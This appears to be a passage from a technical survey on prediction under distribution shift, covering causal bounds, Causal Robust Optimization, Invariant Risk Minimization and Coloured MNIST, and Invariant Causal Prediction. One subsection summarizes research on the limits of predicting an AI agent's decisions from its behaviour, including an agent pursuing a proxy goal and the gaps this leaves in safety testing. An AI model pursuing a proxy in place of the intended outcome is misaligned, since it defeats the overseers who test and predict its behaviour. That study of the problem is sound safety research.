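Y := (X ⊕ H) ⊕ B

and in the second,

X := A ⊕ H
Y := (X ⊕ H) or B

In both sources, H is 1 with probability 0.95 and B is 1 with probability 0.05. A is 1 with probability 0.2 in the first source and 0.9 in the second. The target has the same mechanism for Y as the first source and the same mechanism for X as the second. There is no data from the target.

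The rule "predict not X" expects people who take the drug to stay well and everyone else to fall ill. It errs when X and Y are equal. Since X ⊕ H is just A, Y equals A ⊕ B in the first source, so X and Y are equal exactly when H and B are. This has probability 2 · 0.95 · 0.05 = 0.095. In the second source, the error is 0.9 · 0.05 + 0.1 · 0.095 = 0.0545. (The paper gives these errors as about 0.11 and 0.06.)

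An analyst sees only the diagram and the data:

| | First source | Second source |
|---|---|---|
| No drug, stays well | 4.75% | 0.475% |
| No drug, falls ill | 18.25% | 85.525% |
| Drug, stays well | 72.25% | 9.025% |
| Drug, falls ill | 4.75% | 4.975% |

The first column could arise because the drug prevents illness, or because it does nothing and mostly attracts people who would have stayed well anyway. If the drug works, the rule should do well in the target too, but if it does nothing, the rule's error there depends on who takes it. Neither source has both of the target's mechanisms. The second has the target's mechanism for taking the drug but a different one for illness, so it can't show whether the people who take the drug in the target are the ones who would fall ill.

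If the analyst knew the equations, she could combine the equation for X from the second source with the equation for Y from the first and calculate a target error of 9.5%, but many other equations produce the same table.

### Counting response types

H could stand for any number of hidden variables, which seems to make a search through all possible models hopeless. A 1997 paper by Balke and Pearl found a way around this. However complicated people's hidden traits are, there are only four ways in which illness can depend on a yes-or-no drug:

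- "Always well" people stay well with or without it.
- "Always ill" people fall ill with or without it.
- "Protected" people fall ill only without it.
- "Harmed" people fall ill only with it.

A canonical model represents the hidden causes only by these response types. In the drug example, it consists of eight probabilities, one for each combination of a response type and a choice to take the drug or not. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that, when all observed variables are discrete, replacing every model with a canonical one does not change the bound.

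The diagram's assumptions can then be written as equations. The target shares the mechanism for Y with the first source, so each response type is as common in the target as in that source. It shares the mechanism for X with the second source, so 14% of people in the target take the drug. The equations don't determine how taking the drug is related to the response types in the target. The highest target error consistent with these constraints is the solution of a linear program, which is small enough here to solve by hand.

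In the first source, 18.25% of people fall ill without the drug, so they must be always ill or protected. At least 18.25% of the target population therefore belongs to these two types. The rule is right about all of them except always-ill people who take the drug, and only 14% of the population takes it. The rule is therefore right about at least 4.25% of the population, and its error is at most 95.75%. The following target reaches this limit:

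| Response type | Share of target | Takes the drug | Rule is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always well | 72.25% | no | wrong |
| Always ill | 14% | yes | wrong |
| Always ill | 4.25% | no | right |
| Harmed | 9.5% | no | wrong |

These shares also fit the first source if everyone there who stayed well on the drug would have stayed well without it, everyone who fell ill without the drug would also have fallen ill on it, and the other 9.5% were people the drug would harm.

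At the other extreme, the rule is never wrong if 90.5% of people are protected, the always-well people all take the drug and the always-ill people all avoid it. Its target error can therefore be anything from 0% to 95.75%. The data are also consistent with a target in which people have a 50% chance of illness whether or not they take the drug, so no rule can guarantee an error below 50%.

A randomized trial in the first source would limit how large the rule's target error could be. With the equations above, 90.5% of people would fall ill without the drug and 9.5% with it, so the drug must protect at least 81% of the population. The rule is always right about protected people, so its target error would be at most 19%. The error would still not be identified, but the analyst would know that the rule is much better than guessing.

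### Larger systems and Causal Robust Optimization

Canonical models quickly become too big to use. The lamp's ten switches have 1,024 joint settings, so the lamp has 2¹⁰²⁴ response types. For larger systems, Jalaldoust and colleagues use neural causal models, in which each variable's mechanism is a neural network that takes the variable's causal parents and random noise as inputs. Variables with a hidden common cause receive some of the same noise. The target and each source have their own models, but models that share a mechanism use the same network weights for it.

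Training makes these models reproduce the source data while making the classifier's target error as high as possible. With unlimited data and a perfect search, this gives the same bound as canonical models. To save computation, the algorithm first fits the parts of the target distribution that a source identifies, then keeps them fixed during the search.

Causal Robust Optimization uses this search to train a classifier:

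1. Start with any classifier and search for the compatible target on which it does worst.
2. Generate data from that target and add them to a collection.
3. Retrain the classifier to minimize its highest error on any dataset in the collection.
4. Search again, and stop when the new worst target is hardly worse than those already in the collection.

Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that with enough data, and if each search succeeds, this procedure returns a classifier with the lowest worst-case error.

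They tried it on images of coloured handwritten digits, where the task is to tell whether a digit is at least five. Colour agreed with the label 90% of the time in one source and 80% in the other, and the diagram allowed this relation to change in any way. The search gave these worst-case errors:

| Training method | Worst-case error |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.95 |
| Minimizing the highest error over the two sources | 0.90 |
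| Invariant risk minimization, which looks for a relation that holds in all sources | 0.65 |
| Ordinary training on images without colour | 0.25 |
| Causal Robust Optimization | about 0.25 |

Early in training, the new method's classifier relied on colour, because the first worst-case target linked green almost perfectly to one label. The next target reversed that link, and the classifier then had to learn the shapes of the digits. The first three methods had no access to the diagram, so the comparison mainly shows how much the diagram helps.

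Another simulation tested predictors of Alzheimer's disease at a hospital where the mechanism for blood pressure might differ. In the worst case, two predictors that used blood pressure did no better than chance, while a third that used only a symptom of the disease did better.

For the lamp's monitor classifier, the search reported only about half the true worst-case error. Two other classifiers also have exact answers that can be used to check it:

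| Classifier | Highest error reported | Highest error possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lamp, from switches and indicator | 90% | 100% |
| Drug, "predict not X" | 18% | 95.75% |

These figures are also too low, which matters because people would use such figures as guarantees. The error on any target the search finds is only a lower bound on the worst-case error, and it takes a complete optimization to show that the error can't be higher. In the drug example, flipping a coin has a much lower worst-case error than any of the four fixed rules. Jalaldoust and colleagues conclude that "predict not X" is the best rule in the worst case, but it only ties with "everyone falls ill" for the best of those four.

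### The linear case

Kostin, Gnecco and Yang (2025), in *Achievable distributional robustness when the robust risk is only partially identified*, study a linear model in which the size of the shift has a known limit, which a selection diagram can't express. In every environment,

X = A + η
Y = βᵀX + ξ

where X is a vector of features and β holds their causal effects on Y. The noise terms η and ξ may be correlated because of hidden common causes. The shift A is independent of the noise, and only its distribution changes between environments. The robust risk of a linear predictor b is its highest mean squared error over all permitted shifts.

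Training data identify β only in the directions in which A varied between the training environments. If the target shifts only in these directions, the robust risk is identifiable, even though β as a whole may not be. If the target shifts in a new direction, many values of β fit the data and each gives a different robust risk. Kostin and colleagues therefore take the highest of these risks, which they call the worst-case robust risk. To keep it finite, they assume the length of β is at most a known number C.

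Let β_S be the identified part of β, and let K = √(C² − ‖β_S‖²) be the greatest possible length of the rest. The worst-case robust risk of b is then

γ′ · (K + ‖Rᵀb‖)² + γ · (β_S − b)ᵀM(β_S − b) + (risk of b without any shift).

Here γ and the matrix M limit the shift in directions seen in training, while γ′ limits the shift in the new directions, which are the columns of R. The first term arises because β is unknown in the new directions. A shift there moves the outcome by an unknown amount and the prediction by an amount that depends on b. In the worst case the two move in opposite directions, so both amounts add to the prediction error.

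The best achievable value is at least γ′K² plus the lowest robust risk for the seen shifts alone, so it grows without limit as γ′ increases, whatever the training method. When γ′ is large enough, the best predictor gives no weight to the new directions.

Take a single feature with variance 1 and only one training environment. Suppose that ordinary least squares gives a slope of 0.8, and that C = 1, so the causal slope could be anything between −1 and 1. Leaving out the noise that affects all predictors equally, the worst-case robust risk is γ′(1 + |b|)² + (b − 0.8)²:

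| Slope b | Small shift (γ′ = 0.1) | Large shift (γ′ = 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (least squares) | 0.32 | 12.96 |
| 0.64 | 0.29 | 10.78 |
| 0 (ignore the feature) | 0.74 | 4.64 |

A slope of 0.64 is about the best choice for the small shift, and 0 is the best for the large one.

When the best prediction is not identified, existing robust methods protect against the wrong shifts. Anchor regression, for instance, guards against stronger versions of the shifts seen in training. Kostin and colleagues show that it is optimal when the part of the shift in new directions is vanishingly small, but that its worst-case risk generally grows faster than necessary once that part is large. When the whole shift is in new directions, its risk grows as fast as that of ordinary least squares. This is one explanation for why robust methods often do no better than ordinary training on new data.

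Experiments on gene activity in single cells fit this account. Kostin and colleagues predicted the activity of each of 28 genes from the three genes most correlated with it. They trained on undisturbed cells and on cells in which one of the three predictor genes had been knocked out, then varied the share of test cells with a knockout not seen in training. Anchor regression and a related method did best when the test set had no such cells. When it had some, both did worse than ordinary least squares, and the predictor that minimizes the worst-case robust risk did best. Its advantage grew as the share of these cells increased.

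The theory covers only linear models with shifts in the features. It also depends on C, which the training data cannot determine. In the one-feature example, doubling C would raise the best achievable risk for the large shift from 4.64 to 16.64.

### Predicting what an AI agent will do

*The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) applies the same kind of bound to an AI agent. An observer has watched the agent in one environment and wants to know which decisions it might make in another. Richens and Everitt showed earlier that an agent's decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment reveal its causal model. Here the observer has seen no such changes, so several causal models may fit the agent's behaviour.

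The main result rests on these assumptions:

- The agent chooses the decision with the highest expected utility according to an internal causal model. This only needs to describe its behaviour, not how it works inside.
- The internal model correctly predicts the results of every decision in the original environment. Bellot and colleagues call such an agent "grounded".
- The observer knows the results of every decision there, including the utility, which lies between 0 and 1.
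- The new environment fixes some variables at known values, and the agent knows this.

Take a medical agent that chooses between treatments 1 and 0. Y is 1 if the patient does well, and Z is 1 if the patient's blood pressure is high. The new patients all take a second drug that fixes Z at 1. For patients who would have had Z = 1 anyway, nothing changes. For all others, the internal model could predict any outcome. If U₁ and U₀ are the agent's expected utilities for the two treatments, then

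U₁ − U₀ ≥ P₁(Z = 1, Y = 1) + P₀(Z = 1, Y = 0) − 1,

where P₁ and P₀ are the observed distributions under each treatment. In the paper's example, the right-hand side is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. Swapping the treatments shows that U₁ − U₀ is at most 0.8. Since the difference could be positive or negative, the observer can't tell which treatment the agent will choose.

The bound is tight, so the observer can rule out treatment 0 exactly when the right-hand side is positive. If the treatment doesn't affect Z, this can happen only if Z was 1 in more than half of the original cases. For example, suppose Z was 1 for 90% of patients, and among those patients treatment 1 succeeded 80% of the time and treatment 0 failed 60% of the time. The right-hand side is then 0.72 + 0.54 − 1 = 0.26, so the agent will not choose treatment 0. The general theorem also covers agents that see other information about the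 case before deciding.

Relaxing the assumptions weakens the guarantee. If the internal model's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 in total variation distance, the lower limit in the paper's example falls from −0.4 to about −0.55. If the agent pursues a proxy that is good in at least 90% of the cases where the intended outcome is good, the limit falls to −0.64. Without any known link between the proxy and the intended outcome, the observer can infer nothing. Bellot and colleagues also prove that if the observer and the agent know which variables will change but not how, no amount of past behaviour rules out any decision. This is a serious limitation for safety testing, because developers rarely know exactly how deployment will differ from the test.

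### Wide bounds and uncertain diagrams

Even a bound as wide as 95.75% is useful for the drug, because the source errors of 9.5% and 5.5% would falsely reassure most people. If a bound is tight, nothing narrower follows from the same data and assumptions. Some definitions also allow very wide bounds. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025), for example, calls a causal effect partially transportable whenever its bounds are narrower than the full range from 0 to 1.

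A worst case can be a poor guide to action if it is very unlikely. Jalaldoust and colleagues also give a Bayesian version, which starts from prior probabilities for the response types and produces a distribution over possible target errors. But when several targets fit the source data equally well, their relative probabilities come from the prior, however large the sample.

Wide bounds can also show which data to collect. The randomized trial would lower the drug bound from 95.75% to 19%. Kostin and colleagues suggest choosing the next experiment that would most reduce a predictor's worst-case risk. Sometimes a new experiment removes the uncertainty entirely. *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making* (2026) gives an example in which observations from one source and experiments from another together identify the effect of an action in the target, even though one of the variables in those experiments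 can't be manipulated there.

A wrong causal diagram is a bigger problem than a wide bound. If the analyst overlooks the hidden cause of drug use and illness, P(Y given X) appears to carry over from the first source, and she calculates a target error of exactly 18.6%, which happens to be close to the published 0.18. If she allows for a hidden cause, the bound is again 95.75%. Some bounds require less causal knowledge. The bound for AI agents requires no causal graph, only the values at which the new environment fixes certain variables.

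A few labelled cases from the target can also replace much of this knowledge. In *Adapting, Fast and Slow*, Jalaldoust and Bareinboim drop the diagram, build many candidate predictors from source data and use labelled target cases to choose among them. For the drug, a hundred such cases would be enough to estimate the rule's error to within about ten percentage points without a diagram. Bounds from a diagram are therefore most useful before anyone has collected outcomes in the target, when mistakes in the diagram are also hardest to notice.

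## Coloured digits and the attempt to learn invariance from several environments

The graphical test and the worst-case bounds both need a causal diagram, which is usually impossible to draw for images. But labelled data often come from several environments, such as different hospitals or years, and a relation that differs between two hospitals is not stable. Several methods therefore look for features whose relation to the outcome is the same in every environment, in the hope that it will also hold in the target.

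### Testing every set of features

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, propose a method called Invariant Causal Prediction:

1. For every subset S of the features, including the empty one, test whether Y has the same relation to S in all environments.
2. Discard the subsets that fail.
3. Return the features that belong to every remaining subset.

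The linear version of the test regresses Y on S and checks whether the coefficients and the error variance differ between environments.

If each test wrongly rejects a stable set at most 5% of the time, then the output contains only causal parents of Y with probability at least 95%. The output consists of the features that belong to every subset that passes, and the full set of causal parents is one of the subsets tested. If that set passes, every feature in the output must be a causal parent. The guarantee therefore depends on only one test, so there is no need to correct for the number of tests.

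The guarantee assumes that the mechanism of Y, including its noise, is the same in every environment. The basic version also assumes that no hidden variable affects both Y and its measured causes. The analyst doesn't have to know what differs between the environments, but she can't define them by Y or by an effect of Y. If the blood-pressure clinic split its patients into two groups by their home readings, the relation between dose and pressure drop would differ between the groups, even though the drug works the same way in everyone.

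Suppose the clinic compares its records with those of a sister clinic, which may have a noisier home monitor, more varied doses, or both. With unlimited data, the method gives these results:

| What differs between the clinics | Sets that pass | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all four | empty |
| Home monitor | empty set, {dose} | empty |
| Dosing policy | {dose}, {dose, home reading} | {dose} |
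| Both | {dose} | {dose} |

A different monitor doesn't change how much the patients' blood pressure drops, so Y has the same distribution at both clinics. The empty set therefore passes, and the output is empty. Duplicate features are another common cause of an empty output. If the doctor and the pharmacist both record the dose, each record passes by itself, and the two sets have no feature in common. The output is also empty if the patients' response to the drug differs between the clinics, because then every set fails.

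Peters and colleagues accept empty outputs to avoid false claims. In their 100 simulated settings, their method's rate of false claims stayed at or below 5%, while those of the other methods reached 40% and more. But it was best at finding the exact set of parents in only 23 settings. They also prove that, in linear models with normal noise, the method can identify all the parents if the environments include a separate intervention on every variable other than Y, which few real datasets come close to providing.

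Someone who only wants good predictions could use the passing set with the lowest error instead of the intersection. If only the monitor differs between environments, that set contains just the dose and is safe. If only the dosing policy differs, the set also includes the home reading, so its predictions get worse with a new monitor. The next section gives a four-feature example in which the intersection is also unsafe.

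### Coloured MNIST

Testing every subset of features quickly becomes impractical, since thirty features have more than a billion subsets. Images pose a more basic problem because no subset of the pixels separates a digit's shape from its colour. In *Invariant Risk Minimization*, Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019) therefore tried to learn the features and enforce their stability at the same time.

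Their best-known experiment, Coloured MNIST, uses a standard collection of handwritten digits. The label is 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9, except that the experimenters flip it at random for 25% of the images. They then colour each image red for label 1 and green for label 0, again with random errors. The error rate is 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% in the test environment. The causal graph is

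shape → label → colour,

and only the mechanism for colour changes. The accuracy of the two simplest rules follows directly:

| Rule | Training, 20% colour errors | Training, 10% colour errors | Training data pooled | Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follow the shape | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Follow the colour | 80% | 90% | 85% | 10% |

When shape and colour point to different labels in the pooled data, the colour is right 65% of the time. The most accurate rule on these data therefore always follows the colour, and ordinary training moves towards this rule.

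Pooling the data hides the difference between the two rules, because a single environment in which the colour matched the label 85% of the time would produce the same data. Keeping the environments separate makes the difference obvious, because the accuracy of colour varies between them while the accuracy of shape stays the same. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that people usually shuffle their data before training, which destroys this information. MNIST is an example, since its makers mixed the writers so that the training and test sets would be alike.

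Separate environments are not enough without a method that favours stable relationships. Minimizing the highest error over the two training environments still favours colour, because predictions from colour are wrong at most 20% of the time there, compared with 25% for shape. Invariant Causal Prediction would select no variables, even given shape and colour as two columns, because about half the labels are 1 in both environments and the empty set therefore passes its invariance test.

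### Invariant Risk Minimization

Let Φ be a representation, which turns an image into features, and let w be a classifier that uses those features. Invariant Risk Minimization (IRM) solves this problem:

minimize Σₑ Rₑ(w ∘ Φ) over Φ and w,

subject to: in every training environment e, no other classifier on top of Φ has a lower risk than w.

Here Rₑ is the risk in environment e, and w ∘ Φ means applying Φ and then w. For squared error and cross-entropy, the constraint requires the average outcome given Φ(X) to be the same in every environment, at all values of Φ(X) that the environments share. Colour violates it, because a red digit has label 1 with probability 80% in one environment and 90% in the other. Shape satisfies it. A representation that ignores the image also satisfies it but has higher risk.

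The constraint is hard to enforce because checking it means solving another training problem in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues replace it with a penalty. In this practical version, called IRMv1, Φ outputs the prediction itself and w is a single number fixed at 1:

minimize Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (dRₑ(w·Φ)/dw at w = 1)²].

The derivative is zero when multiplying all the predictions by a number slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the risk in that environment. The number λ sets the penalty's strength.

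If labels, shapes and colours are coded as +1 or −1 and the loss is half the squared error, the best colour-only predictor for the pooled data is 0.7 times the colour. This coefficient is too large for one environment, where 0.6 would be best, and too small for the other, where 0.8 would be best. The derivatives are 0.07 and −0.07, so the penalty is 0.0098·λ. The best shape-only predictor is 0.5 times the shape in both environments, so its penalty is zero. The total risks before the penalty are 0.51 for colour and 0.75 for shape, so the shape predictor has a lower penalised risk than this colour predictor once λ is above about 24.

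Arjovsky and colleagues report these accuracies for small neural networks:

| Training method | Training environments | Test environment |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRMv1 | 70.8% | 66.9% |
| Ordinary training on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible shape rule | 75% | 75% |

The 87.4% is more than the 85% that the best possible rule would score on new images from these environments, so the network had probably memorized some of its training images. IRMv1 removed most of the dependence on colour without requiring anyone to identify colour as the problem in advance. With that knowledge, a researcher could have trained on greyscale images and gained another six percentage points.

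The result did not carry over easily to similar data. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) applied the original IRM code to a coloured-digit dataset with two colours per label, dividing the data into environments in two different ways. IRM did no better than ordinary training with either division, although training on greyscale images worked perfectly.

### How many environments are enough

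Arjovsky and colleagues proved a guarantee for linear models. If there are d observed features and the representation keeps r independent combinations of them, about d − r + d/r environments are enough, provided they differ sufficiently. With 100 features and r = 50, that is 52 environments. They called this result pessimistic and expected two environments to be enough for many problems, as in their experiment.

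Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse invariant risk minimization (IRM) in a simple model. Some hidden features have the same relation to the label in every environment, while the relation of dₑ others varies. All the features have normally distributed noise, and the observed data are a mixture of them. If the mixture is linear, IRM recovers the best predictor based on the stable features when there are more than dₑ training environments. With dₑ or fewer, its solution relies on unstable features, even with unlimited data from each environment.

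The following example shows why. Suppose the brightness and contrast of an X-ray both have noise variance 1, and their averages depend on the hospital and on whether the patient is sick:

| | Brightness, sick / healthy | Contrast, sick / healthy | Sum, sick / healthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training hospital A | +2 / −2 | +1 / −1 | +3 / −3 |
| Training hospital B | +1 / −1 | +2 / −2 | +3 / −3 |
| New hospital | −2 / +2 | −1 / +1 | −3 / +3 |

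Brightness and contrast each have a different relation to the disease at A and B, but their sum has the same relation at both. If half the patients are sick at each hospital, a predictor that uses only the sum satisfies the IRM constraint exactly and is right 98% of the time in training. A predictor that uses a truly stable feature with averages of +1 and −1 would be right only 84% of the time. At the new hospital, the predictor that uses the sum is right 2% of the time.

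Adding a third training hospital would usually reveal that the sum is unstable. If its averages for sick patients were +1 for brightness and 0 for contrast, the sum would average +1 there instead of +3. In general, each environment adds one equation that a misleading combination has to satisfy, and each unstable feature adds one unknown. X-rays probably have far more unstable features than any study has hospitals.

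For nonlinear mixtures, Rosenfeld and colleagues prove that a predictor can nearly minimize the penalized objective and still fail. It behaves like the best stable predictor on almost all the training data, but like an ordinarily trained one in any environment far enough from the training environments. If the unstable features reverse their relation to the label there, its accuracy is close to zero. Neither the objective nor more images from the same environments rule out such a predictor, though the theorem doesn't show that training will find it.

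By 2020 other researchers had proposed alternatives to IRM, such as penalizing the variance of the risk across environments. This penalty also works for the simple rules on coloured digits, because the colour rule's error varies across environments and the shape rule's doesn't. But Rosenfeld and colleagues extend their theorems to these alternatives. A variance penalty can also penalize a stable predictor merely because one environment has noisier labels.

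### What the penalty misses

Even with the right environments, the practical penalty can miss a violation of the constraint that it replaces. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, reduce Coloured MNIST to two binary features, shape and colour, which allows exact calculations. With the original error rates, a predictor that has zero penalty and the lowest training risk uses only the shape, as intended. They then change the numbers so that shape is right 90% of the time, and colour 80% and 75% of the time in the two training environments. These are the resulting risks, again as half the squared error:

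| Predictor | Training, colour 80% right | Training, colour 75% right | Test, colour 10% right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| IRM with its original constraint | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Lowest risk with zero penalty | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.38 |

(The paper prints 0.28 for ordinary training in the test environment, but the predictor it gives has a risk of 0.30.)

The predictor with zero penalty does worse in the test than one trained in the ordinary way. On a scale from −1 to 1, it outputs 0.96 when shape and colour both point to label 1, and 0.29 when only the shape does. The correct values are 0.95 and 0.38 in one training environment and 0.93 and 0.50 in the other, so the predictor is too confident when the features agree and not confident enough when they disagree. The penalty is still zero because it measures only whether rescaling all the predictions together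 would help, and the two mistakes balance in both environments.

All three predictors follow the shape, so they give the same yes-or-no answers and are right 90% of the time in every environment. They differ only in how confident they are. Kamath and colleagues prove that this kind of failure can persist even with infinitely many training environments.

They also point out that the average label for a given shape will differ slightly between two finite samples even if the true relation is identical, so a strict constraint would reject the stable predictor too. A looser constraint would allow small differences, but may also allow a predictor that relies on colour if colour's reliability differs little between the environments.

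### DomainBed and the choice of settings

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who also co-wrote the IRM paper, compared methods of this kind with ordinary training under equal conditions in their paper *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*. Their test suite, DomainBed, originally contained seven datasets with several environments each, nine baseline algorithms and three procedures for choosing settings such as λ. When carefully implemented, ordinary training matched or beat the best results on all the datasets. Tests on tabular data, covered in a later section, also give little support to methods that look for stability.

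Part of the difficulty is choosing the settings without labelled target data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that a method is incomplete unless it includes a procedure for this. On Coloured MNIST, an engineer who chose λ by accuracy on held-out images from the training environments would select a network that relies on colour, because colour predicts the label with 85% accuracy there and shape with 75%. Using accuracy in the worse of the two environments wouldn't help, since colour is still 80% accurate in that one. She would need images from an environment in which colour is much less reliable, but she could also train on those images if she had them.

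Later work has not overturned the DomainBed result for methods based on a stable relation to the label. In *Why Domain Generalization Fail?*, Vuong, Vo and colleagues (2025) still say that these methods do not consistently beat ordinary training. They report that ensembles, including methods that average a network's weights from different stages of training, do much better.

They argue that a representation can lose useful information when training forces it to look alike in every environment. Once a network has discarded part of a digit's shape, no classifier on top of it can recover that part. They also argue that ensembles encourage a network to keep more of the information about the causes of the label. Their method tries to align the environments without this loss, and they report better results than earlier methods in all their experiments.

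But their theory doesn't cover Coloured MNIST, because it assumes that unstable features add nothing to the prediction once the causes of the label are known. The experimenters chose each digit's colour based on its final label, so colour still helps to predict the label even when the shape is known.

### Which relation should stay the same

IRM requires P(Y given Φ(X)) to be the same in every environment, which is the wrong requirement for some data. In the earlier X-ray example, a patient with the lung sign has an 88% chance of disease at North hospital and 32% at South, so the sign fails the requirement.

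A predictor that uses both the sign and the token satisfies the invariance constraint, because the constraint compares only feature values that both hospitals share, and North uses only round tokens while South uses only square ones. Its practical penalty is also zero, because it is optimal at each hospital. IRM would therefore reject the sign alone and accept this predictor, which fails at East. This is a realistic worry, because Zech and colleagues' networks easily recognized hospitals.

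Veitch and colleagues' condition for anti-causal data gives the right answer here because it accepts the sign and rejects the token. *The Causal Structure of Domain Invariant Supervised Representation Learning* (2022) argues more generally that different notions of invariance contradict one another, and that the right choice depends on the causal structure.

Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to learn which notion fits the data. Their method considers three conditions on a representation:

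- It is independent of the environment given the label.
- The label is independent of the environment given the representation, which is slightly stronger than the IRM constraint.
- The representation is independent of the environment.

During training, the method measures how much the representation violates each condition and gives more weight to the condition it can best satisfy while still predicting the label. Behnam and Wang report that the method beats those that use a fixed condition on Coloured MNIST and reaches the best accuracy on three image datasets from DomainBed. Their guarantees assume that the data follow one of three causal structures and that the environments differ enough to distinguish them.

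Coloured MNIST is a weak test of whether a method has found the right structure, because the digit's shape satisfies all three conditions. Colour violates the first two but satisfies the third, since about half the digits are red in every environment. Arjovsky and colleagues noted that methods based on the first condition could in principle solve Coloured MNIST as well as IRM.

Another approach gives the learner more information. In *GRIT*, Bai, Currie and colleagues (2025) use pairs of inputs that should get the same prediction, such as the same bird against two backgrounds. A pretrained network, left unchanged, turns each image into a list of numbers. They subtract the two lists in each pair, find the directions in which these differences vary most, remove those directions from all the data and then train as usual. For the coloured digits, the difference between a red and a green copy of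 the same digit would show which direction to remove.

This improved average accuracy on shifted data for each of eight training methods, on versions of Coloured MNIST and of a dataset of birds with misleading backgrounds. Bai and colleagues also bound the target risk, assuming that the remaining features have the same relation to the label everywhere. Under their conditions, the part of the bound caused by having too few pairs, or pairs that are too noisy, shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of pairs.

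Making the pairs requires someone to decide that the background doesn't matter, which is knowledge that would otherwise go into a causal graph. This is often much easier than drawing such a graph for an image. But if no pair varies a misleading feature, nothing in the pairs trains the method to remove it. In an experiment with pictures of cars, combining pairs with different backgrounds and pairs with different nearby objects worked better than using either kind alone.

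### Stable in the sources, unstable in the target

Suppose each coloured digit also has a thick or thin border, which matches the label 80% of the time in both training environments, independently of shape and colour. An ideal version of IRM discards the colour and keeps the shape and the border. When shape and border disagree, it follows the border, which is right more often, so its accuracy in training is 80%. If the border matches the label only 10% of the time in the target, the model's accuracy falls to 10%.

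The method worked correctly here, because the border was stable in all the data it had. If the border stayed reliable in the target, discarding it would lower accuracy by five percentage points with no benefit. As with the hospital tokens, more data of the same kind can't show whether the border will stay reliable, but a third environment with different borders could.

Guarantees that extend beyond the training environments therefore have to assume that those environments are varied enough. Vuong and colleagues show that it is sufficient for the training environments together to contain every combination of causal and unstable features, but they note that nobody can verify such conditions from a few environments. The linear guarantee of Arjovsky and colleagues likewise assumes that each new environment rules out some of the remaining candidate predictors. Environments that all had the same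 kind of border would not rule out the predictor that uses the border, however many there were.

Knowing the hidden causes would be another way to decide, but stability alone can't identify them. Bing and colleagues prove that this holds even when the environments include interventions of every strength on all the hidden causes of Y, because a predictor can undo any reversible scrambling of those causes and give the same predictions. The scrambling doesn't harm prediction, and they show that the robust predictor is unique under such a wide range of interventions. Two training environments that differ only in how reliable the colour is provide a much narrower range. They were enough for Coloured MNIST because the experimenters had varied the one feature that would change in the test.

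## A skin-cancer example: how large a shift must be before causal features win

Dropping an unstable feature reduces accuracy if nothing changes, and the benefit depends on how far the feature shifts. Kostin and colleagues' 2026 paper on causal invariance in small samples gives a linear example simple enough for us to calculate how large the shift must be before dropping the feature improves accuracy.

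### Four features and a shift of size t

A model predicts the severity of a skin cancer, Y, from two causes and two symptoms. We can think of the causes as genetic predisposition (X₁) and sun exposure (X₂), and of the symptoms as the colour (X₃) and texture (X₄) of a mole. In the source,

X₁ := U₁
X₂ := U₂
Y := X₁ + X₂ + U_Y
X₃ := Y + U₃
X₄ := Y + U₄

where the U's are independent noise terms with mean 0 and variance 1. In the target, the lines for X₁, X₂ and X₃ each gain a constant t, while the lines for Y and X₄ stay the same.

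The best predictor that uses only the causes is X₁ + X₂. Its error is U_Y, so its risk is 1 in both populations. Adding texture lowers the risk because X₄ − X₁ − X₂ = U_Y + U₄, which is a noisy measurement of the part of Y that the causes don't explain. The best guess of U_Y is half of that measurement, which gives the predictor (X₁ + X₂ + X₄)/2. Its error is (U_Y − U₄)/2, so its risk is 1/2 in both populations.

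Colour provides a second such measurement, and the best predictor from all four features is (X₁ + X₂ + X₃ + X₄)/3. Its error in the source is (U_Y − U₃ − U₄)/3, with a risk of 3/9 = 1/3. In the target, the measurement from colour is too high by t, so the prediction is too high by t/3 and the risk is 1/3 + t²/9.

| Features | Target risk | t = 0 | t = 1 | t = 2 | t = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both causes | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
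| Both causes and texture | 1/2 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| All four | 1/3 + t²/9 | 0.33 | 0.44 | 0.78 | 1.33 |

The model with all four features beats the one without colour until t = √1.5, about 1.22. It beats the model with only the causes until t = √6, about 2.45, when colour has shifted by almost two and a half times the standard deviation of its noise.

Other sets of features can do better at moderate shifts. The two symptoms alone have a target risk of 3/7 + t²/49, which stays below 1/2 until t = 1.87, although this set fails the graphical test. It does well because two errors partly cancel. The model underestimates how much more severe the target cases are, but the shift in colour pushes its predictions back up. If colour shifted by −t instead, the risk would be 3/7 + 25t²/49, so the advantage is unreliable.

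The best linear predictor for the target is the four-feature model minus t/3, which has a risk of 1/3 at every t. An analyst who knows that the shift changes only constants, and not the equation for Y, can find this predictor from unlabelled target data. The average of Y in the target must equal the average of X₁ + X₂, and the four-feature model's average prediction exceeds this by t/3. Without that knowledge, the analyst has to decide which features to trust.

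### Why Invariant Causal Prediction returns only one cause

Suppose the analyst has two source populations that differ only in average genetic predisposition, X₁. The relation between Y and a set of features is the same in both sources if the set contains X₁, and different if it doesn't. Eight of the sixteen possible sets contain X₁, and X₁ is the only feature they all share, so Invariant Causal Prediction returns X₁ alone.

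The output is correct, since X₁ is a cause of Y, but it is a poor basis for prediction. The model that uses only X₁ predicts Y = X₁ and has an error of X₂ + U_Y. When sun exposure rises by t in the target, the model's risk is 2 + t², which has no upper limit and is higher than the four-feature model's risk at every t. This problem was not visible in the sources, because sun exposure had the same distribution in both.

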